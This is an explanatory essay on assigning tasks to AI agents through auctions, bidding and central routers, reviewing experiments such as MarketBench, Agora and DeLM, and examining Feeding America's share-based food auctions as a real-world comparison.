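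Gemp and colleagues demonstrated the collapse in a simulated translation network, where each agent translated between two languages and a finished translation earned $1. The best route from French to Korean went through Spanish and English and cost $0.04. With one agent on each link, the first-price market failed completely. A second-price market would have worked only with subsidies. At the Spanish stage, for example, the buyer would have paid nothing and the platform would have given the seller $0.88.

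With two agents per link, whose costs varied by up to 50% in either direction, the first-price market worked with two of the four bidding methods tested. In one of the failing methods, an agent bid at random around its estimate of its rival's bid, so it lost half its auctions even when the estimate was right. With four agents per link, all four methods worked.

The chain collapses because B keeps money that A needs. If B shared the operator's goal, it would bid the full 10. Alternatively, the operator could cover A's costs directly. Fixed bids can cause a similar shortage. In Qi's economy, an agent that wakes up with no competitors enters with a bid close to zero, so the agent before it earns very little until copies push the price up.

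### Markets with a central assessor

Language models judge their own chances of success poorly, as MarketBench found, so Gemp and colleagues gave each agent a small separate program to set its bids instead of asking the model. The program learned from past sales what winning was worth and how far below that value to bid. The researchers used first-price auctions, which lose little value when competition is strong.

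| Test | Market | Comparison | Market's cost per task | Comparison's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | 73.4% | 48.4%, one agent | 0.102¢ | 0.035¢ |
| HotpotQA | 85.0% | 84.8%, one agent | 0.344¢ | 0.042¢ |
| Omni-MATH | 74.83% | 72.59%, prompted router | 0.28 revisions | 0.24 revisions |

Within each row, both sides used the same language model. In News Market, agents had to answer questions about invented corporate scandals whose facts were spread across four document collections. Two agents searched each collection, one with narrow queries and one with broad ones, and a sales agent wrote the answer. In HotpotQA, ten agents could each read one paragraph, and the answer depended on two of the paragraphs. The single agent could choose among all ten by title.

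The market clearly won in News Market, at about three times the cost, but only tied in HotpotQA, at about eight times the cost. In HotpotQA, the market's agents cost less than half as much as the single agent. The rest of the market's cost came from an assessor, a central language model that rates every agent from 0 to 10 at each step on how useful it would be next.

The assessor does much of an orchestrator's work. Its instructions in News Market set the order of the job by having it rate the sales agent at 0 or 1 while facts are missing and give high ratings to the agents that can find them. Each agent's bidding program receives little besides this rating. None of the three tests includes the obvious alternative of giving each step to the highest-rated agent without any bidding. The single agent also received only a prompt, whereas the market had learned from earlier tasks. The 25-point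 lead in News Market could therefore come from the assessor, the specialised search prompts or the training as much as from the auction.

Bidding can hurt performance. When the agents learned their bids with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the market's success rate fell to 40.0% in News Market and 58.0% in HotpotQA, well below the single agent's rate in both. As competition grew during training, winning became less profitable. PPO treated these smaller profits as failures and lowered the bids further. An orchestrator that acted on the ratings directly would not have this problem.

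Omni-MATH is the fairest comparison because the router could also decide when to stop working on a problem. In the market, an agent that submits the current answer bids against agents that want to check or revise it, and work stops when the submitter wins. The market was more accurate than always revising once (70.54%) or twice (71.80%), and it made far fewer revisions. It also scored 2.24 points higher than the router, a difference that was unlikely to be due to chance in a statistical test on the same problems. But the market used a trained estimate of the value of further work, while the router was a language model told to answer "finish" or "refine", so a router trained on the same data might have closed the gap.

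All these systems sell the entire job to one agent at a time, so one agent can't repair a program while another writes the manual. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes dividing the state into separate goods that different agents can own and work on at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have not yet tested the idea on a task, and they note that agents may want goods in combination, which can make the right prices very hard to compute. Selling the whole job avoids this pricing problem, but every other agent has to wait while the owner works.

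## Controlled comparisons: bidding against a central router for language-model tasks

Few of the learning experiments include the obvious alternative to an auction, a central program that gives each job to the agent it expects to do best. Fradkin and Krishnan tested that alternative in MarketBench, published in April 2026. They also measured how well agents can forecast their own success, which most auctions depend on.

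In Fradkin and Krishnan's model of bidding, the principal pays an agent only if it succeeds. An agent with cost *c* and probability of success π therefore has to ask for *c*/π to break even, and an agent that knows it will fail cannot make a profitable bid. They prove that if a finished task is worth more than either agent costs, bidding never does worse than always using one agent or always running both. It does strictly better whenever a fixed rule would sometimes pick the wrong agent, pay two agents for the same result or pay for an attempt that was bound to fail. In the earlier example of a cheap agent and a strong one, bidding gained 7.3 per task and the best fixed rule gained 5.

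The proof assumes that each agent knows whether it can do the task. If the cheap agent instead believes it can do everything, it wins every task, and the average gain falls to 4, which is less than the operator would get by always using the strong agent. If the cheap agent claims every task it can do and half of those it can't, the gain is 5.65. Bids can therefore help even when many are wrong, but they have to distinguish, to some extent, the tasks an agent can do from those it can't.

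### What the models predicted

Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source Python programs. Each task comes with tests that check whether a repair works. Before attempting a task, each model read the problem and estimated its chance of solving it in one try and how many tokens it would use.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average stated chance | Tokens used | Tokens expected | Forecasting skill |
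|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 35,800 | 14,800 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 53,100 | 18,300 | +0.018 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 56,000 | 1,800 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 4,000 | 2,600 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 25,000 | 2,900 | −0.195 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 28,300 | 2,600 | −0.305 |

The skill column compares each model's forecasts with a constant forecast equal to its overall success rate. Both get a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Negative skill means the constant forecast was more accurate. Only the two Claude models beat the constant forecast, and only slightly. An operator that knew the other four models' success rates would have made worse forecasts by using the models' stated probabilities instead.

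The models' success rates were all between 75% and 81%, while their average stated chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%. They also underestimated their token use. *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, an essay by Fradkin and Krishnan, reports that the median estimate was about a fifth of actual use, and Gemini's was about a fiftieth.

A simulated auction turned these errors into money. Each model bid on its own against a random price limit between $0 and $1, and won if its bid was below the limit. Its bid was the payment at which it would expect to break even:

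(token cost + 2 × (1 − *p*))/*p*.

Here *p* is the stated chance of success, and the 2 is a $2 penalty for failure. If the tokens cost 5 cents, a stated chance of 93% gives a price of 20 cents, and a stated chance of 63% gives $1.25, which is above any possible limit. Gemini's stated chances averaged close to 93%, and GPT-5.2's averaged close to 63%. Both models solved the same share of tasks, so the right price for each would be 54 cents, but Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

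Gemini earned the most, about 30 cents per task, because it could solve most of the tasks and a low bid seldom did much harm. GPT-5.2 earned less than 1 cent per task, although it could have earned 39 cents if it had known which tasks it could solve. With no rivals in the auction, underconfidence lost more money than overconfidence. Overconfidence does more harm when a model can take work from a better one.

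Fradkin and Krishnan next gave each model a summary of its own results on the other tasks, including how over- or underconfident it had been. The models' average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true success rate of 79.0%. But average profit fell slightly, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, and overall forecasting skill remained just below zero.

Fradkin explains that a market needs forecasts that are not only calibrated but also higher for the tasks a model is more likely to solve. A model that solves 80% of tasks and always forecasts 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its bids contain no information about which tasks to give it. The summaries corrected the models' overall confidence but gave them little information about the task in hand. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may forecast better. They also solve more of these tasks, but that doesn't by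 itself make them better at predicting which ones they will fail.

### The same models with a router

For the comparison with a router, the models did real work on 50 of the tasks. Each bid contained an asking price, a chance of success and an expected time. The operator gave the task to the model with the highest score, calculated as

*p* × (value − asking price) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected cost.

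The penalty grew with *p*, the model's stated chance of success, but the score multiplied the penalty by 1 − *p*. When *p* was above 25%, the deduction therefore shrank as *p* rose, so a model could still improve its score by overstating its chance. If a repair failed the tests, a different model got one more try.

In its first run, the market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone, also with two tries per task, solved 24. But this compares six models with one, so Fradkin and Krishnan ran a second comparison in which a router replaced the bidding. The router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the task descriptions and information about the six models and chose a model for each task. The models, the tests and the time limit stayed the same.

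| Rule for assigning work | Tasks solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 for everything | 24 |
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Market, with each bidder's past record | 28 |

The two market runs followed nominally identical rules, but their results differed by six tasks, which is more than the gap between the router and either run. So the results don't show that the router is better than the market, or that past records improve bidding. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the market's weaker second run mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more often and performed poorly.

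A router that used no bids did about as well as the market, so most of the market's early lead over GPT-5.2 probably came from having six different models and passing failed tasks to a different one. Even the benefit of using different models is uncertain. In the first comparison, the market solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 missed, and GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the market missed. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

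The comparison was also not quite even, because the router had summaries of each model's reputation and the bidders in the second market run had no such records. The market run with past records is therefore a fairer comparison, and its result differed from the router's by one task. Similarly, in the simulated office building, the market's advantage over independent controllers disappeared once the controllers had the same information.

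Settling the question would require much larger samples. If each rule were tested on its own set of tasks, a study would need about 600 tasks per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 percentage points. Testing both rules on the same tasks could reduce that number. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses a broader design that varies models, tasks and team structures across 260 configurations. It tries to predict the best structure from measurable properties of the task, such as how easily it splits into parts.

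The working environment mattered more than the rule for assigning work. In the market experiment, a model had to write each repair in one go, without running any tests. GPT-5.2, working alone with a command line and test results, solved 37 of the same 50 tasks. It solved 35 in another run with better tools and twice the time, and used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the market's first run.

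Fradkin and Krishnan think this expense makes good allocation more valuable, since an operator would want to save the expensive treatment for tasks that need it. They suggest an agent should bid a schedule showing its chance of success at each budget, not a single price. A schedule also did better than a single number in Weitzman's model. But language models that cannot forecast one probability well are unlikely to do better with a whole schedule.

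### A hub that splits the work

The MarketBench router only chose which model would do a task. Many orchestrators also divide the task and combine the results, which creates more opportunities for improvement and error. *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a post on Krishnan's blog Strange Loop Canon, compared three arrangements on 15 tasks that Krishnan wrote. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, the strong model acted as a hub that split each task among three workers and revised their combined answer. The third was a market in which three models bid for the whole task, a judge checked the answer, and another model could try if the first one failed.

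| Arrangement | Average score, out of 10 | Total cost | Score on the five reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Hub and workers | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |

The market matched the single model at a slightly lower cost and beat the hub at a quarter of the hub's cost. But its good average depended on the reasoning tasks. On the ten coding and synthesis tasks, the single model averaged about 8.3, the hub 7.5 and the market 7.3. One probability problem, which only the market ever got right, may explain most of its lead in reasoning. On a test of five tasks, getting one fully right instead of fully wrong adds 2 points to the average, which equals the market's entire lead over the single model in reasoning.

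Krishnan thinks the market did well on reasoning because of independent retries, and the single model did well on coding because it could keep the whole design in view. The hub did best on a task of tidying up a program, where validation, discounts and final assembly could go to different workers. The market had trouble with coding partly because of poor bids. In 4 of its 15 coding runs, no model took the job.

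This experiment changed how the models worked on a task as well as how tasks were allocated, so it is weak evidence about bidding itself. A hub could also give a whole problem to one model, check the answer and try another model if it was wrong. The results do suggest that orchestrators shouldn't split every task by default, because splitting used far more computation here and usually didn't help.

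### Correcting the bids centrally

If an operator has records of a model's past performance, it can correct the model's stated confidence before using it. *Agora*, published in July 2026, does this in two stages. It first groups similar tasks and uses public benchmark results to learn how stated confidence relates to accuracy in each group. It then keeps adjusting the correction if it can find out whether answers were right. For one version of the model Grok, these corrections reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to about 2.

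The tests used two models per benchmark. The table compares auctions with and without the correction against the better single model, in percent:

| Benchmark | Better single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
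| SPIQA, figures in research papers | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision, mathematics with images | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the better single model on four of the five benchmarks. The correction reversed all four results, though only barely on SciCode, for which it was trained on competitive programming instead of scientific code. A simpler rule, which starts with the cheaper model and switches to the stronger one when repeated answers disagree, beat the corrected auction on SciCode with 45.4%.

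Some of the other gains came from sources other than the auction. On MMLU-Pro, having a central planner first divide each question into steps raised one model's accuracy from 68.1% to 70.0% without any auction. Adding the auction raised it to 70.7%. Accuracy reached 71.9% only when the system learned the correct answers as it went along, and an operator seldom has those answers. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the corrected auction's advantage over the raw one is one problem.

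SPIQA provides the best evidence for dividing work between models. Grok was better at finding the right figure, and Qwen was better at reasoning about it. The auction sent 81% of the finding steps to Grok and about a third of the reasoning steps, mostly the harder ones, to Qwen. The benchmark specifies the steps in advance, so the planner did not contribute to this gain.

Agora computes every bid itself and picks the highest. An orchestrator could do the same, so the results support consulting the agents and correcting what they say, but they are not evidence for letting the agents trade. Fradkin and Krishnan recommend a similar approach, in which the operator weights each bid by the bidder's reputation.

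Payments can discourage false bids, but they don't give agents knowledge they lack. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction that pays the winner the value of its answer, if successful, minus the runner-up's score. An agent's score is the value of success times its stated chance of success, minus its cost. If success is worth 10, an agent with a 90% chance and a cost of 2 scores 7. An agent with a 40% chance and the same cost scores 2 if it bids truthfully. It could win by claiming 95%, but its expected payment would be 4 − 7 = −3, so it would expect to lose 5 after its cost.

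The payment rule therefore gives an agent that knows its chance is 40% good reason to say so, but it cannot stop an agent that mistakenly believes its chance is 95% from bidding that number and winning. MarketBench suggests that the problem with language models is mostly this overconfidence rather than deliberate misreporting. An operator could let repeated losses use up an overconfident agent's budget, but it could also record the agent's failures and correct its next bid directly.

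In tests with 11 older language models on six benchmarks, the auction beat every central router. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines quality and cost, its lead over the best router ranged from 0.0003 to 0.03. Small neural networks made the bids by predicting each model's success from the question's text, and a central operator could run the same networks. The auction also moves the work of learning about each new model from the router to the model's provider. This is useful to a platform that buys from many companies, but saves little work overall when one organisation owns everything.

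### When a better estimate is worth paying for

An operator can also put more resources into estimating which agent will do best, but the estimate may use more than it saves. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats this decision as a search problem that Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. Each model is a closed box with an uncertain prize, and Pandora can pay to open boxes one at a time and keep the best prize she finds.

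His solution gives each box a reservation price *u*, the value of a prize already in hand at which opening the box would just be worth its cost *c*:

E[max(*V* − *u*, 0)] = *c*,

where *V* is the unknown prize. Suppose a box contains 10 or nothing with equal probability and costs 1 to open. Then ½(10 − *u*) = 1, so *u* is 8. If Pandora already has a prize of 5, opening the box gains her 1.5 on average, but if she has 9, she loses 0.5. The best plan is to open boxes from the highest reservation price down and stop when the best prize so far exceeds every remaining reservation price.

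A router can also choose a model without getting a detailed estimate first, which makes the problem NP-hard to solve exactly, so Fisch and colleagues use an approximation. Their router starts with rough estimates based on similar past questions and gets a detailed estimate only when it might change the decision enough to justify the charge. The table shows the average loss from choosing the wrong model plus the charge for detailed estimates, averaged over a range of charges. Lower values are better.

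| Rule | Mathematics, 2 models | Factual questions with document search, 3 models | General benchmarks, over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap estimates only | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Every detailed estimate | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Detailed estimates when the leading models are close | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Pandora's router | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

Checking every model was wasteful, especially with more than 100 to choose from. A simple rule of looking more closely when the leading models are nearly tied did almost as well as the full method. However, the rule's total number of checks was taken from Pandora's router, so an operator without that number would have to set its own.

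The source of the detailed estimates also matters. For mathematics, a separately trained model read the question and the first 20 tokens of a model's attempted solution, then predicted whether the solution would succeed. This reduced the average squared error from 0.154 to 0.096, so a short sample of a model's work may be a useful alternative to asking how confident it is.

Fisch and colleagues also studied a version in which one agent decides for itself whether to pay for a better estimate. It sees a price equal to its rivals' highest estimate and can take the question at that price or leave it. The agent's decisions improved the overall allocation when the rivals' estimates were accurate, but when those estimates were noisy, the agent increased its own profit and made the overall result worse.

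This can happen because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose an agent would produce 7 on a question and the best rival estimate is 8, but rivals with such estimates produce only 6 on average. The team would gain 1 if the agent took the question, but at a price of 8 the agent would lose 1, so it declines. An agent that shares the team's objective should take the question anyway and treat the price only as evidence about its rivals.

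### Training agents to bid

Trading with one another is harder for models than making a single forecast. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic market experiments with language models in place of people. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than they did with people, or not at all, and the resulting allocations were less efficient. But developers have mostly trained these models to do tasks, not to judge whether another model should do them instead.

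In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained this judgement directly. They build on *Economy of Minds*, but their agents' bids are fractions that change with training. If the last agent to act bids 0.8 and the team earns 10, that agent gets credit for 2 and passes 8 back to the agent before it. In one test, a logger, a miner and a smith, each a separate 4-billion-parameter model, worked together to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft.

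To train the bids, the system returned to a moment when two agents had wanted to act, let the runner-up act instead of the winner, and played the episode to the end. If the team earned more this way, training made the winner more likely to bid low in that situation. Each bid thus became a learned estimate of whether the team would benefit if that agent acted.

Xu and colleagues then kept the trained agents' skills fixed and changed only how the team chose who would act. The average rewards over 32 game worlds were:

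| Method of choosing who acts | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Trained bids | 41.5 |
| Untrained bids | 27.2 |
| Graph-of-Agents, the best other method tested | 25.4 |
| Taking turns | 23.8 |

The standard errors were between 4 and 6 points, so the advantage of trained bids is fairly clear, but the other methods are hard to tell apart. This is encouraging evidence that models can learn when to take part. However, the agents had developed their skills alongside the bidding, which favours bidding. None of the alternatives was a central router trained on the same replayed episodes, though such a router could also learn from them who should act. Replaying a moment with a different agent is easy in a game, but much harder after an agent has sent an email or changed a live database.

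### A shared notebook and a queue

A team can also work without prices or a planner. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) designed DeLM, in which agents coordinate through a task queue and a shared record. Once an agent claims a task from the queue, no other agent can take it. As soon as the agent has a usable result, it adds a short note to the record, with any files attached. It also records failed approaches so others can avoid them. Every agent can see what the others are doing.

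Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with single agents and with centrally managed teams on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on live computer systems. In each comparison, every system used the same model, either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The single agents were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can also manage their own assistants. The comparisons also included AOrchestra, a separate system with a central orchestrator.

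| Arrangement | Astra: solved | Astra: minutes | Astra: cost | Opus: solved | Opus: minutes | Opus: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.7% | 27 | $9.01 | 81.7% | 131 | $20.31 |
| Single agent with its own assistants | 71.7% | 20 | $25.80 | 80.0% | 139 | $30.88 |
| AOrchestra | 70.0% | 26 | $11.94 | 76.7% | 157 | $24.22 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 17 | $13.65 | 93.3% | 65 | $17.91 |
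| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 13 | $23.90 | 89.2% | 53 | $29.98 |

Two DeLM agents were faster and more accurate than either centrally managed arrangement, at a similar or lower cost. Four agents were faster still but slightly less accurate than two, because each agent relied more on parts that others had built and a fault in one part could spread. The comparison used only ten tasks, with three runs of each, and with Astra the success rate of two DeLM agents had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs. The large time savings are therefore more convincing than the exact accuracy figures.

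The central systems lost time because the main agent had to wait for its assistants and pass their results along. On one task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting. On a second set of ten software tasks, using assistants cut Claude Code's success rate from 71.7% to 50.0%. Part of this drop came from an adjustable setting that ends a session after ten minutes of waiting. The experiment thus shows weaknesses in these particular orchestrators, and a better one might let assistants read one another's notes.

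DeLM was fast because its agents could see who was working on what. In a task to design an optical device, for example, one agent saw that another had claimed the same set of adjustments, so it stopped its own search and worked on something else. Without this information, two agents took longer than one because they often started the same work. The source of DeLM's accuracy is less clear. Removing parts one at a time never lowered accuracy by more than 3.3 points, which leaves most of its 12 to 13 point lead over a single agent unexplained.

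The notes contain far more information than a price. An agent could have learned from a price that a kind of work was in demand, but not that a particular repair had failed or where to find a half-finished component. Reading the notes took up a manageable 2% to 18% of a team's total cost.

DeLM didn't need to find the best agent for each task, because all its agents in a given test were copies of one model. The first agent to claim a task was usually as suitable as any other, apart from what it had learned along the way. With six different models, as in MarketBench, a first-come queue could give a hard repair to the weakest one. An operator could keep the queue and the shared notes but use a router or corrected bids to assign each task. None of these experiments tested that combination.

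## A deployed system with before-and-after data: food banks that bid with shares

Feeding America, a US charity network, collects surplus food from manufacturers and distributors and sends it to about 210 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. It allocated this food through a queue from the late 1980s until 2005, when it switched to bidding. Economists have studied what the food banks received under both methods, so this is a rare case where an internal market can be compared with the central system it replaced.

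### A queue for donated food

In the queue described in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017), a food bank's place depended on how much food it had received compared with its "Goal Factor", a measure of need based mainly on the number of poor people in its area. When a donor offered a truckload, Feeding America called the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to decide and would have to collect the load at its own expense. If it declined, Feeding America called the next one. A refused load still counted as food received, because Feeding America wanted to clear warehouses quickly and keep donors willing to give.

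The queue's designers wanted every client to get the same number of pounds of food, and a food bank with 1% more measured need did receive about 1% more. But the queue counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of chicken. Feeding America also supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, which came from local shops and producers.

Suppose Feeding America offered a truckload of yogurt to a food bank whose refrigerators were already full of yogurt. The manager could refuse and lose her turn, or accept yogurt that would probably spoil, while a food bank with empty refrigerators waited further down the queue. Feeding America couldn't tell which of the two had room, and a stock report from last month wouldn't have helped much. Hayek thought a central board could not collect this kind of local, short-lived knowledge.

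Asking everyone at once would not have worked either. Prendergast points out in his Chicago Booth essay *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks* that if Feeding America had asked who wanted a truckload of macaroni and cheese, every food bank would have said yes.

### Auctions in an artificial currency

A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and four University of Chicago academics, including Prendergast, spent over a year designing a replacement, called the Choice System. One director told Prendergast that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets, but he later became one of the system's keenest users. The food banks voted for the plan and practised on a trial version for three months before the real auctions began in July 2005.

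The auctions work as follows:

1. Each food bank has an account of "shares", which can buy only food in the auctions. Feeding America set the opening balances in proportion to measured need.
2. Feeding America lists the available truckloads online at least two hours before bidding closes.
3. At noon and 4 p.m. each weekday, it opens the food banks' sealed bids. The highest bidder for each load wins and pays its bid.
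4. At midnight, Feeding America returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to need.

If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 2% of the network's measured need gets 200 at midnight, whether or not it bought anything. Prendergast (2015), in an early draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, recalls that this rule reassured directors who feared that big food banks would take all the best food. If Los Angeles paid many shares for frozen chicken, the other food banks would receive most of them that night.

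Several other rules protect small food banks. Bids are sealed, so a large food bank can't have someone watch the auction and outbid everyone at the last minute. Food banks with less than the median measured need can borrow shares without interest to bid for an expensive load, then repay the loan with at least half of their later allotments. Neighbouring food banks can bid jointly and split a truckload. Prendergast argued for a second-price auction, which gives bidders less reason to bid strategically, but the committee preferred to have winners pay what they bid because that rule was clearer.

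Bids can also be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by collecting a load that nobody wants. A food bank can sell its own surplus food in the auctions and keep the proceeds, less a 10% tax. Each year Feeding America adjusts the number of shares to the amount of food, so that past prices remain a useful guide for bidding.

### Why food banks don't bid for everything

Shares are worthless outside the auctions, but a food bank that spends 5,000 shares on cereal today has 5,000 fewer for pasta next week. This discourages excessive claims only if next week's auctions are worth saving for. Prendergast notes that over a million pounds of food pass through the system each day, so a manager who wants none of today's loads seldom has to wait long for a better one. Food banks also expect to keep taking part indefinitely. Software agents that existed for only one night would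 have no reason to save artificial currency beyond that night.

Managers must also be able to save without being penalised. Shares don't expire, and a food bank's future allotments don't depend on how much it has spent, so nobody needs to use up a budget before year-end. The exception is that a food bank stops receiving shares once it holds 200,000. At that cap, it gives up very little by spending, but it probably has plenty of food already and would still have to pay real money for the truck.

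Bidding with real money would also have made food banks reveal what they wanted most, but the best fundraisers would have had the most to spend. With shares, Feeding America could decide how much each food bank could claim and let the food bank's manager decide what to claim. Equal treatment therefore meant giving food banks with equal need equal purchasing power rather than equal amounts of food. The need formula introduced with the auctions gives a weight of 0.73 to each person below the poverty line, 0.22 to each person between the line and 185% of it, and 0.05 to anyone richer.

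The formula doesn't count food from local donors. The committee considered giving smaller budgets to food banks near major food producers but kept finding exceptions, such as one that was close to a big distributor and still short of food. In a 2016 draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast shows that equal budgets can still correct for differences in local donations. A food bank that gets plenty of dairy locally, for example, will spend its shares on something else. He proves that if food banks know the prices and can't influence them, giving them equal shares per client and returning spent shares evenly each night can lead to the best distribution of all the food, including the food that Feeding America doesn't control.

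Budgets were necessary because the food banks' goals only partly matched. They had a common mission, and when the committee first met they were already giving one another 86 million pounds of food informally. But each manager was responsible for the clients of one region. If the managers had all cared equally about every client in the country, Feeding America could have asked them how full their refrigerators were and believed the answers. It would still have had to work out whether a truckload of pasta would do more good in Ohio or in Texas.

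### What changed after 2005

Within seven months, 97% of the food banks had won at least one load, although the smaller ones were slow to spend their shares at first. Feeding America offered to bid for any that found the process too difficult, but food banks asked for this only when a manager was on holiday.

Prices differed far more than anyone had expected. The old queue counted a pound of cereal the same as a pound of fresh produce, but between 2005 and 2011 a pound of cereal sold for as much as 49 pounds of produce. Many food banks bid little for produce because they already had nearly as much as they could use.

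To see who bought what, Prendergast divided foods into cheaper and more expensive kinds, and food banks into those that bought more of the expensive kinds than average and those that bought less. The table shows average purchases in millions of pounds a year, assuming that both groups spent the same proportion of their shares:

| | Cheaper food | More expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| The mix every food bank would have had under the queue | 1.91 | 0.57 |
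| Food banks that favoured cheaper food | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Food banks that favoured expensive food | 1.15 | 0.69 |

In practice, the food banks that favoured expensive food left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the other food banks. Those others received 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than under the queue. Prendergast sorted the food banks by what they bought, which partly accounts for the difference in mix but not the difference in the total amount.

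When he repeated the exercise over two-month periods, the differences in purchases of cheap food were much larger. These larger differences partly reflect luck in the auctions, but they also suggest that many needs were temporary. A planner who learned each food bank's usual preferences would still have missed those needs.

Prendergast (2022), in the final version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the new distribution raised the food's value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks got 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little nutritional loss. Food banks also chose loads closer to home, which saved another $16 million a year in transport. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds.

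The rise in donations is the hardest of these results to credit to the auctions. The queue handled 200 to 220 million pounds a year from 2000 to 2004, and the auctions handled 328 million in 2006. Only about 18 million of that came from food banks selling their own surplus. The auctions may have attracted the rest of the increase by clearing donors' warehouses faster, which also let Feeding America accept food it once would have refused because it might not have found a taker in time. Prendergast's best evidence is that food banks took 192 million pounds in the first seven months, compared with about 140 million in the same months of a normal year.

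But Hurricane Katrina struck in the second month of the auctions and may have brought in extra donations. Over the following decade, the food Feeding America distributed by all routes doubled from 2 to 4 billion pounds, partly because it began buying a lot of food, so the auctioned part might have grown anyway. The 2005 reform also changed the need formula and admitted some organisations that the queue had left out. Fuel prices rose at about the same time, which would have made nearby loads more attractive under any system that let food banks choose. No comparable network kept its queue, so there is no control group. Prendergast had also helped design the system he was evaluating.

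Outside events are less likely to explain the change in who received what. Under the queue, a food bank with 10% more need than another got about 10% more pounds. Under the auctions it got only 4.3% more, and this figure stayed about the same every year from 2006 to 2011. The new need formula can't explain the drop, because Prendergast used the later measure of need for both periods. Larger food banks were choosing better food or leaving shares unspent. So the food banks clearly used their freedom to choose, though they might have made similar choices under a system without prices.

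### Working out values from bids

To compare the auctions with other methods, an economist needs to know what each load was worth to each food bank. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, estimated this from winning and losing bids placed between 2014 and 2017. Since first-price bids fall short of full values, Altmann had to work backwards from them. If a load is worth *v* and a bid of *b* wins with probability G(b), the expected gain is G(b)(v − b). The best bid then satisfies

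v = b + G(b)/G′(b),

where G′(b) is how fast the chance of winning rises with the bid. Suppose the chance rises evenly from 0 for a bid of zero to 1 for a bid of 10,000. Then G(b)/G′(b) equals *b*, so a bid of 3,000 reveals a value of 6,000. Altmann estimated the chances of winning from the pattern of winning bids.

The full model also has to account for the food already in the warehouses, which Altmann couldn't observe and had to infer from the bids. After winning one type of food, a food bank was 35% less likely to bid on the same type over the following days, and the length of the pause suggests how quickly it gave the food out. When ten loads of dried food were on offer, the average food bank bid on each with a probability of 3.5%. With thirty loads, the probability fell to 1.3%, so the food bank placed about the same number of bids in total, which suggests that it had limited room. Changes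 in stocks accounted for an estimated 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bids, so the information Feeding America had lacked was mostly about what each warehouse held that day.

Altmann then simulated how the same food banks would have fared under other rules. The table shows each method's value as the amount of food per day that would be worth the same if distributed through the Choice System. Zero means Feeding America hands out nothing.

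| Method | Value, in tons a day | Food placed, in tons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Choice System | 320 | 300 |
| Auction of each load as it arrives | 270 | 295 |
| Offers to every food bank in turn, nearest first | 240 | 307 |
| Offers to every food bank in turn, by place in the queue | 232 | 303 |
| Old queue, with at most ten offers per load | 215 | 227 |
| Offer to the nearest food bank only | 64 | 62 |
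| Random assignment, with almost no right to refuse | −383 | 320 |

The Choice System beats the old queue by 105 tons a day, a gain of about 49% over the queue's 215 tons. Altmann reports the gain as 32.7%, which is its share of the Choice System's 320 tons. On average, 88% of the food banks were better off with the auctions, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount.

The queue did badly partly because food banks were about three times as willing to accept a given load. They didn't know when the next offer would come, so they took food that another food bank needed more. Random assignment did worse than handing out nothing because it filled warehouses with unwanted food. The size of that loss depends on the model's assumption that storage costs rise ever more steeply.

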